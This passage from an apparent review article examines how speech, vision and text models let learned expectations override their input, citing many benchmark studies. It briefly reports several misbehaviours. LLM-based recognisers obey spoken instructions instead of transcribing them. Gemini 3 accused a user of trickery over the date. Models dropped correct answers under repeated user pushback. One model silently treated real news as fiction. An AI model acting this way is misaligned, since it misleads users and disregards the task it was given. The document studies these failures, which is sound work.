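| Whisper-tiny | 1.7 | 16.8 | 31.6 | 63.9 | 28.1 |
| Whisper-medium | 0.4 | 6.2 | 14.4 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.7 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 0.1 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 18.7 | 9.7 |
| wav2vec2 (no language model) | 0.0 | 13.7 | 14.8 | 19.6 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B (LLM-based) | 0.7 | 22.8 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 17.2 |

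Larger Whisper models hallucinated less, although the gains shrank as the models grew. Their encoders and decoders both grew, so either could be responsible. The turbo model helps to separate the two, because its encoder is the same size as large-v3's but its decoder has only 4 layers instead of 32. Turbo and large-v3 had the same average hallucination rate. OpenAI trained turbo further after removing the layers, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it gives no sign that the larger decoder invented more.

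Qwen2-Audio better fits the expectation that a stronger language model invents more. On medical conversations, its word error rate was about half that of wav2vec2 (25.5% against 47.9%), yet it hallucinated on more recordings. The LLM-based recognisers, by contrast, did well under masking. Differences in training may explain this, since Qwen2-Audio is an older, general audio model, while Qwen3-ASR was built for transcription.

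Atwany and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of speech differs from audiobooks by comparing the models' average internal numbers. Larger differences went with larger increases in hallucinations (correlation 0.91), as one would expect if the learned prior fits unfamiliar speech poorly. But word error rates followed the difference almost as closely, so unfamiliar speech may simply cause more errors of every kind.

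GPT-4o mini's labels are also imperfect. It agreed with a human annotator on 60% of a sample of bad transcripts, while two annotators agreed with each other on 71%. HuBERT, another recogniser without a language model, had a hallucination rate of 100% on recordings the researchers had altered to fool recognisers. The hallucination label therefore seems to cover garbled text as well as fluent invention.

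### Translating or obeying the speaker

Pretraining on text gives a decoder abilities that a recogniser doesn't need. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, describe four ways in which LLM-based recognisers fail:

- The model translates part of the speech, for example by turning a sentence that mixes Mandarin and English into one language. This category also includes changes of script.
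- The model follows an instruction instead of transcribing it. If the speaker says "please translate", it translates.
- The model repeats words in a loop that the audio doesn't support.
- The model leaves out most of the speech.

Loops and missing text also occur in older recognisers. Translating the input or obeying it is a different kind of error, because the model has often recognised the words correctly. Its training makes it more likely to reply to a request than to copy it word for word, and this overrides the transcription task. An accurate translation is still based on the input, so it isn't a hallucination in the sense used here, although Kuang and colleagues count it as one.

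This work can't tell us how common these failures are, because the researchers searched for recordings on which each model failed. They wanted to test a remedy that re-ranks likely tokens by their fit to the audio, and kept 400 recordings for every combination of model, data source and trigger (mixed-language speech, spoken instructions or misleading written prompts). A language model identified the failures, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 373 in a sample of 400.

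One of the four models was Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which had inserted few words in the masking test. That test used English sentences read aloud, so the model had little chance to translate or follow instructions. A recogniser can therefore do well on damaged speech and still fail when someone switches languages or gives an instruction.

### Questions about audio without words

Audio-language models transcribe recordings and also answer questions about them. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 such models "What does the speaker say in the recording?" when the recording contained no intelligible speech. Ten of them gave an acceptable answer at most 8.4% of the time.

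For one recording, MiMo-Audio output "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal output "and subscribe for more videos!" Both sound like lines from online videos, so Whisper isn't the only model that produces such phrases when it has no speech to transcribe. GPT-4o-Audio invented a passage about rising tuition costs. Qwen2-Audio output "Kids are talking by the door", which is one of the two sentences that actors read in RAVDESS, a widely used collection of emotional speech.

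The question makes invention more likely because it implies that someone is speaking. The scoring also exaggerates the problem. For the same recording, a model called Pengi answered "static", which Zhao and colleagues didn't mark as correct, although they accepted "There is white noise" from another model. The 11th model, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.93% on these questions, but in the published example it replied that it had no access to the recording, so its high score may come from refusing to answer.

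In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,000 answers to HalluAudio's questions. These checks found far fewer hallucinations than HalluAudio's own scoring did, because that scoring can count admitting uncertainty as a hallucination.

Their own benchmark asks 12,000 questions about ordinary clips. Half are misleading, such as asking how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The other half ask for outside facts related to the clip, such as who recorded it. Across ten models, between 36.1% and 74.8% of answers contained a hallucination. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 36.5%. A language model judged the answers from written descriptions of the clips and agreed with human annotators 90.1% of the time.

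On questions about the content of a clip, Gemini hallucinated in 9.5% of answers for speech, 62.6% for other sounds and 73.6% for music. Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words give a model something definite to check the question against, while music and other sounds require more interpretation.

Newer and larger models weren't always better. Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion parameters, hallucinated in 68.2% of its answers about clip content, compared with 48.2% for the older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. The two models differ in much more than size, so this doesn't show that a larger language model caused the increase.

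### Answering without the audio

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the recording either. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the questions from three audio benchmarks without the audio. They removed the audio rather than replacing it with silence, because silence is an input that can affect the answer. On average across the eight models, accuracy without audio was 60% to 72% of accuracy with it, depending on the benchmark. One question asked for the source of a "moo" sound, which anyone could answer without hearing the recording.

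Part of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing, since random answers to the multiple-choice questions would be right about 25% of the time. The last column shows how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Guessing | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 29% |
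| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 42% |

Training on audio also made the models better at answering without it. On MMAU, the text-only language models they were built from averaged 37.4%, seven points less than the finished models without audio. Audio Flamingo 3, for example, scored 75.0% with audio and 60.9% without it, while its original language model scored 45.5%. Much of its improvement over that model therefore came from learning to predict the answers to such questions from the text alone.

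## Do vision-language models report what they expect to see?

A vision-language model takes in an image and a question and writes an answer. When a picture shows a familiar object with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs, the model usually describes the ordinary version. Many models also describe an image when none was provided, and some text-reading models replace odd words with more likely ones.

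### How an image enters a language model

Most of these models join a vision encoder to a pretrained language model, much as an LLM-based recogniser joins a speech encoder to one. The encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projection, usually a small network, converts these lists into image tokens in the format the language model uses for its own tokens. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image tokens, the question and any standing instructions are then put into one sequence. The language model then writes its answer token by token, and again there is no fusion weight to turn down.

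Each token can draw only on earlier ones, and the image usually comes before the question, so the model processes the image without any information from the question. Chen and colleagues suspect that this makes relevant details harder to retrieve later.

As with audio, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the input. Researchers separate seeing from expecting with three tests:

- They change one detail of a familiar object, so that the image supports one answer and the prior another.
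- They remove the image, so that any visual detail in the answer must come from training or from the wording of the question.
- They print meaningless text and ask the model to copy it. The prior is little help in guessing the words, so accuracy depends mainly on what the model extracts from the image.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to alter the logos on cars and shoes, and wrote code to alter flags, chess positions and game boards. People reviewed the generated images and rejected unclear ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table also includes GPT-5, which the researchers tested later.

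| Altered subject | Correct, five models | Usual number, five models | Correct, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 94.14% | 4.76% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% | 14.95% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% | 25.83% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% | 84.72% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% | 18.15% |

On these subjects, the five models averaged 9.2% correct and gave the usual number 87.5% of the time. The paper's overall figures are less extreme, at 17.05% and 75.70%, because they include two other tasks. One uses yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. The other uses grids with one odd cell, where the expectation comes from the neighbouring cells rather than from training. Across all seven tasks, GPT-5 scored 30.72% and xAI's Grok-4 scored 17.71%.

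The best evidence that the prior caused the errors is how often the wrong answers were the usual number. A model that was just bad at counting would sometimes say that a five-legged dog has three or six legs. All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but that doesn't show that they can count, since "four" is the right answer for almost any dog.

After looking at the altered animals for two seconds, people counted the legs correctly 93.75% of the time. With only 0.2 seconds, they were correct half the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time, so people also fall back on expectation when they have little evidence.

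Cues to the object's identity made the models less accurate. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy over the seven tasks rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. Accuracy fell to 12.56% when they printed the subject's name above the picture. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reported more success with prompts that directed some open models to a specific part of the image.

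Training a model to point at objects helped more. Molmo-72B, which can mark each item's position before counting, was right about 48.90% of the altered animals overall and 90.11% of those where it marked positions first. The model selected which pictures to mark, and those may have been the easier ones.

Larger models gave the usual number more often. The rate rose from 52.56% to 67.94% between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 58.96% to 72.31% between the two sizes of Pixtral. Stronger language models therefore seem to invent more, a pattern the speech results didn't consistently show. But the larger models also made fewer errors of other kinds, and the larger Pixtral was slightly more accurate than the smaller one.

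A later benchmark, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), suggests that the effect of model size depends on the question. On altered images, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL correctly judged whether something was present 74.4% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. On counting, the larger model scored 13.0% and the smaller one 14.8%. GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2% on the original images to 15.1% on the altered ones, and 84.5% of its answers matched the prior. In the benchmark's industrial category, however, GPT-5 did better on altered images than on originals (85.1% against 72.6%). The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

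### Describing an image that isn't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of them. The models were answering from memory, and the researchers call such descriptions mirages.

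On questions that required transcription, Gemini 3 Pro "read" a handwritten note as a reminder to check the date on the milk and gave a full Texas number for a missing licence plate. GPT-5 identified a missing tissue slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the same slide as heart muscle.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. It reported diseases more often than normal results, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. A medical app could create a similar situation if an image failed to upload.

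In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models on 19,004 samples that included unrelated, blank and noisy images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a likely reason. The usual training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering when it should decline. Whisper's training data probably had a similar gap, with few examples of empty transcripts.

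Models can also score well on image benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. As with the audio benchmarks, some of that accuracy comes from guessing. The next table shows an estimate of how much of GPT-5.1's advantage over guessing remained without the images, assuming four answer options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the others.

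| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Guessing | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 57% |

The wording of a question can reveal a lot about its answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

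GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They take this as a sign that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present. But they also asked for a written reason, so the change in instructions could explain some of the drop.

These results show that a model can answer without an image, but not that it ignores an image when it has one. GPT-5.1 scored 18 to 28 points higher with the images than without them.

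### Copying text that means nothing

Transcribing the text in an image of a page is the visual task closest to transcribing speech. DeepSeek-OCR, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, encodes the image as a small number of vision tokens, which a language model turns back into text. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), says the system can recover more than ten text tokens from each vision token.

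Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* how much of that text the language model was guessing. They printed the text of 112 English pages in several versions. In one, they replaced key words with absurd ones, so "published" became "breadboxed". In another, they shuffled the letters within 10% of the words. A third contained only strings of random letters. The table gives precision, roughly the share of the output that matches the page, for three settings. Tiny uses the fewest vision tokens and Base the most.

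| Setting | Ordinary text | Absurd words | Shuffled letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.00% | 76.75% | 76.70% | 19.84% |
| Small | 95.23% | 91.56% | 86.55% | 42.12% |
| Base | 97.93% | 97.31% | 93.99% | 61.70% |

Absurd words made almost no difference when the model had plenty of vision tokens, but it relied much more on what was likely when it had few. The same pattern appeared in speech, where systems that heavily compressed the audio tended to insert more words.

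Individual errors show the prior's influence. The model corrected "ayreadl" to "already", turned "eepetadr" (a scrambled "repeated") into "expected", and read "Squeaker" as "Square". Correcting a typo is an error when the task is to copy the page, though it may be welcome in a search engine.

Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of the accuracy in the compressed settings comes from "linguistic hallucination". A prior is useful when it helps a model recover the right word, and random letters are harder to encode as well as harder to guess. A letter chosen at random from the 52 upper- and lower-case letters carries log₂ 52, or about 5.7, bits of information. A letter in an English sentence carries much less, because its neighbours make it predictable. The same few vision tokens may therefore have lost some of the random text before it reached the language model. In the published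 example, the model turned "pWxZCks" into "piwZckus", which is closer to a misreading than to an invention.

The random text was legible. PaddleOCR-v5, which recognises text in separate stages and relies less on a language model, fell only from 94.44% on ordinary text to 89.53% on random letters, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 98.69% to 56.78%. The researchers credit the staged design, but the only other staged system they tested, MinerU, failed even on ordinary text because it treated the whole page as one box. The design also can't be the whole explanation, because MonkeyOCR-3B, which they class as end-to-end, still reached 79.97% on random letters.

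On overfilled pages, the model behaved much more like Whisper does on noise. The researchers printed longer and longer stretches of a story on one image, and as the letters became impossible to resolve, the model replaced the story with other fluent text. In one example, the Base setting copied the opening almost perfectly at 2,500 tokens. At 3,000 it began with an invented sentence about the growth of the Internet, and at 3,500 it fell into a loop. At 8,000 it wrote that the text was a placeholder for an image.

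### When does the image stop affecting the answer?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured the image's influence on each token by running the model twice, once normally and once with the image features set to zero:

Δ = log p(token | image, text) − log p(token | zeros, text)

If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.3 without it, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. A value near zero means the image had little effect on the token's probability.

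On 30 photographs, the average for the model LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.39 in the first half of its descriptions to 0.07 in the second. This means the image made a typical token about 1.5 times as probable in the first half, but only 1.07 times as probable in the second. For another model, Shikra, the average fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

This decline doesn't prove that the later words were wrong. Once a model has correctly written that a man is flying a kite on a beach, the text alone makes "sand" likely. The image has already influenced that word through the earlier ones. This may be one reason Δ was a weak guide to hallucination. It ranked a hallucinated word and a supported word correctly only 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. For a third model, InstructBLIP, Δ stayed near zero, and Zhao and colleagues consider it uninformative for that model. All three are older models with 7 billion parameters.

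The researchers also tried lowering the probability of tokens with low scores, which is one of several methods that contrast a model's output with and without a clean image. The results were mixed, and they relate this to a 2024 study by Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, which found that stronger grounding in the image does not always reduce hallucination. A model can depend heavily on an image and still misread it, as with an optical illusion.

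### Did the encoder lose the detail?

A prior can override only evidence that reaches the language model. If the encoder misses a dog's fifth leg, the language model has no evidence to override and answers from its prior.

Vo and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, to test a small version of LLaVA-OneVision on new pictures of four-legged and five-legged mammals. The probe told the two apart with 95.26% accuracy from the encoder's output and 89.08% accuracy from the last layer of the language model. But the complete model's answers were only 49.71% accurate, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

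The encoder's output therefore contained the information, unless the probe had learned to spot traces of image editing instead of legs. Besides its bias towards four-legged animals, the model is poor at using what its encoder provides. On plain drawings of four or five rectangles, where memory gives little reason to expect either number, the probe reached 99.42% and the full model only 65.52%.

Visual evidence can also survive inside the model but be too weak to outweigh the prior. A probe that is right 95.26% of the time corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of its answer. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for four legs (an invented figure) and the probe indicates five, Bayes' rule still gives odds of about 50 to 1 for four. "Four" would be the sensible answer for ordinary photographs, but it is wrong here because the researchers filled the test with exceptions. People also expect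 four legs and still count five, so the picture must contain stronger evidence than the model is using.

Chen and colleagues found signs of the same problem in LLaVA-1.5. In some of its attention heads, the parts that set how much the model draws on each token, the ten most heavily weighted image tokens all came from the background. A token on the relevant object received about a tenth as much attention. When the researchers removed the dominant tokens one group at a time, the object emerged, so its detail had still been present but outweighed. The model's benchmark score improved until they had removed ten.

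Loss of visual information better explains errors on very small details. The five models counted altered elements correctly in 17.57% of shoe logos but only 0.44% of car logos, which take up much less of the picture. But tripling the image resolution raised average accuracy across all seven tasks by less than three percentage points. The clearest evidence for loss comes from DeepSeek-OCR, whose accuracy on random letters tripled between the Tiny and Base settings.

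## Do text models trust their training over the text they are given?

Today's language models usually follow a document they are given, even when it is false and they would have answered correctly without it. The exceptions include well-known phrases, statements that look absurd, and facts that have changed since training. Older models ignored their input more often, and some of the first careful measurements of this came from machine translation.

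### How much of a translation comes from the source?

In translation, the source sentence corresponds to the audio. Each new token depends on both the source and the prefix, which is the tokens already written. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measures how much the source and the prefix each contribute to a prediction.

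Their method starts from the score of the model's preferred token and works backwards through the network. At every layer, it divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each one added. The total stays the same throughout, so at the input the shares add up to 1:

source share + prefix share = 1

The source share was 1 for the first token, which has no prefix, and fell as the translation grew. To imitate a bad start, the researchers replaced the prefix with the opening of an unrelated sentence. The source share dropped at every position, even when that opening was a single token. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, drew more on the source than one trained on 1 million.

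A high source share doesn't mean a translation is correct, and the figures depend on the settings used. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions, because including negative ones gave patterns they found unreasonable. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) proposes the simpler method of adding random noise to the source or the prefix and measuring how much the next token's probability varies.

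Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical text and had native German speakers check the translations for hallucinations. The models hallucinated on 1–2% of medical sentences, but on 33–35% of sentences from software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. "We found him" became "Do not pass it". A verse telling readers not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", which reads like a warning from a medicine leaflet.

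Wang and Sennrich attribute hallucinations partly to exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from a correct prefix, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, which may be wrong. They tested this by scoring random medical sentences as if they were translations of the unfamiliar text. Only the first few tokens were clearly less probable than those of the correct translation. After that, the wrong sentence was about as probable as the right one, so continuing it carried no penalty. In other work, a wider search produced empty translations. Here it produced more hallucinations, raising the rate from 27% with a beam size of 1 to 39% with a beam size of 50.

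Training the model on its own translations, scored against the correct ones, lowered the rate from 33% to 26% at the usual beam size. Both papers are dated, since they studied small systems built for a single language pair. But the mechanism they describe, in which a wrong opening weakens the input's influence on everything after it, applies to any model that writes token by token.

### Documents with the answer swapped

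Researchers can use question answering to test whether a model relies on its memory or on a document that contradicts it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced that answer throughout the passage supplied with the question. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still output "Germany".

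They considered only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

The table gives this ratio for a model trained on questions that people typed into Google. It also shows the effect of adding altered passages to the training data, with the substituted answer marked as correct. Accuracy is measured on the unaltered passages.

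| Test questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New, answer seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New, answer not seen | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| About news articles | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

The model mostly answered from memory instead of the passage when the answer had appeared in its question-and-answer training, and almost never did so otherwise. Model size also mattered, as it did with the altered pictures. For answers seen in that training, the ratio rose from under 15% in the version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in the version with 11 billion.

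The models may have ignored the text they were given because their training passages were unreliable. A search program had supplied those passages, and some didn't contain the answer. The worse the passages were, the more the models later ignored what they read. In terms of Bayes' rule, they had learned to treat a passage as weak evidence. Models trained only on passages that contained the answer relied on memory much less.

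The ratio leaves out answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute, and these were common. After the researchers changed a passage so that "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Human graders judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, so awkward wording may have caused some of the errors.

Later studies found much less reliance on memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts Longpre and colleagues' results with those of Xie and colleagues, whose models followed the supplied text 96% of the time when it was fluently written rather than patched. Chen and colleagues found that models given 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

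A model can also rely on memory when the text doesn't contradict what it learned, because familiar names make a document easier to reason about. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark, tests for this by replacing people, places, dates and 11 other kinds of detail with fictitious ones, while keeping the question and the steps to the answer the same. If a model does worse on the fictitious version, its memory was helping it on the original.

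### Changing a fact by degrees

Longpre and colleagues treated the passage as correct by definition, so a model that always followed the passage would get a perfect score. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) included both cases where only the document was right and cases where only the model's own answer was right.

The researchers wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, recent news, dates, names and places. Each model answered once without a document and again with one. The researchers then altered the answer in the document. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, heavily or comically, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

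| Model | Followed a false document | Kept its own correct answer | Kept its own wrong answer against a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 4.1% |

The first two columns cover cases where only the model was right, and the remaining answers matched neither source. The last column measures override as the term is used for speech and images, and the rate is small for every model. Models more often erred by giving up a correct answer. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers filled the test with errors.

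The models weighed the two sources to some extent, following the document less often the further its answer was from their own. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The correct figure in the document was 30 mg. GPT-4o gave the document's figure when it was 30 or 45, but went back to 20 when it was 3, 12 or 300.

The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the tokens of that answer. Raising this probability by 10 percentage points made the model about 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document, depending on the questions.

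Sometimes a model combined its training with the text. From memory, GPT-4o answered that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. When the document gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered Simferopol, which is correct. It seems to have treated the name as a misspelling of a real one, perhaps with help from the rest of the text.

GPT-4 followed documents less often when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the text. Adding four related documents reduced how often GPT-4o followed a false document from 58.2% to 38.3%, but it also reduced how often Claude Opus followed a correct one, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

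Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between the two answers automatically. They ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, with or without a document, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it kept its own wrong answer over a correct document about four times as often as before.

On the news questions, which came from articles published in March 2024, GPT-4o was right 8.8% of the time without the article and 97.1% with it. Guessing when there is no document is a separate failure. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* measures it with the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the testing firm's benchmark of factual knowledge.

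### Newer models and live search results

More recent tests also show models giving up correct answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On tasks that called for the model's own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

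The contradiction can also come from the user. Researchers from UNESCO and University College London asked 15 models climate questions and repeatedly disagreed with correct answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots changed correct climate answers under pressure* (2026), every model eventually accepted some of the user's errors, though not every model changed every answer. A user's disagreement is some evidence that an answer is wrong, but repeating the disagreement adds very little.

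Chatbots that search the web have to judge pages that someone may have written to mislead. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked AI tools about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

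Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got a less encouraging result the same month. Several models repeated false claims about faked images and the news, both before and after the charity published a correction. A test like this can't show whether a model never retrieved the correction or read it and gave it too little weight, unless the researcher knows which pages the model read.

Researchers have looked inside models for a mechanism that chooses between memory and the document, but haven't found a simple one. Yu and colleagues identified attention heads that seemed to promote one source or the other. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues later found these heads can swap roles after a slight change in how strongly the sources conflict.

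### Phrases that models know by heart

Override is easiest to produce when the training text contains the same sequence of words thousands of times. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners. Four of them set a strong prior against the prompt, including these three:

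- Memo Trap asks for a familiar saying with a new ending. The model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and the wrong option is "fonder".
- Resisting Correction asks the model to copy a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors".
- Redefine gives a symbol a new meaning, such as π = 462, and asks for the first digit of π.

Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50%. Human reviewers agreed with every answer in the samples they checked. On Memo Trap, the smallest models in nearly every family scored above 50%, and accuracy fell as model size increased. GPT-4 scored below 50%, and below all the GPT-3 models. In two families, training to follow instructions made accuracy on Resisting Correction fall more steeply with size.

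*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM on the tasks. The largest version of PaLM was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. The last column shows that version's accuracy when the prompt included one worked example and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with reasoning |
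|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 98.1% |

The decline partly reversed on two of the tasks, but the largest model still did worse than the smallest on all three until it was given an example and could reason before answering. On Memo Trap, the example alone raised its score to 65.9%, and reasoning added the rest of the gain. The scoring also changed, from picking the more probable option to writing an answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models have learned to complete the saying but not yet to give the instruction priority.

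Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, so they may well avoid this error, but PaLM's scores can't show whether they do. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent errors in general. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. The error also persisted in specialised models. In 2025, DeepSeek-OCR changed "ayreadl" to "already", failing the same kind of test as a model that corrects "prios".

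### Models that disputed the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model insisted that it was still 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It dismissed Karpathy's proof and accused him of trickery. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as writing, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now".

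Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users described similar disputes, some about who held political office. In an earlier case, described on a Google developer forum in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed 2025 dates in a user's files to "a system clock issue". When the user asked about this, it responded with an apology, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

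A model's output doesn't always reveal that it has trusted its training over the text. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which Gemini 3 was asked to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The summary of its reasoning called the true events a "purely fictional scenario", but the model continued editing for style. A user who read only the edited text might not have noticed the mistake, but a model that takes news for fiction has little reason to check the facts.

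These are anecdotes about one company's models from 2025, and they don't show how often this happens. They also contrast with GPT-4o's 97.1% on news questions. In that test, the prompt told the model to use the article, and the answer was usually a number it had no strong expectation about. Models do have a strong expectation about the year, because almost everything they have read fits an earlier one.

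Some resistance to correction would make sense if the user's word were the only evidence, since users do try to trick chatbots. But the mistake lay mainly in the prior. People use a model only after its training data end, often for a year or more, so a model with data through 2024 should have assigned 2025 a high probability before Karpathy's first message. Gemini 3 seems to have used the dates in its training text as its estimate of the present. The recogniser in the quiet office had the same mismatch between training and use. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Google had caused the problem by training the model to resist prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions in a text to take control of a model. Nobody in the discussion tested the idea.

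Language models seem to have trouble with changing facts more generally. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes or is disputed was the best predictor of a model's failure to be persuaded by a supplied text, better than how well known the fact is. This is a problem for anyone who gives a model documents to keep it up to date, because the text has least effect on the facts that most need updating. It also seems at odds with ClashEval, where less confident models were easier to persuade, because a model that had read several answers to the same question would presumably be unsure.

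### When is it right to keep the prior?

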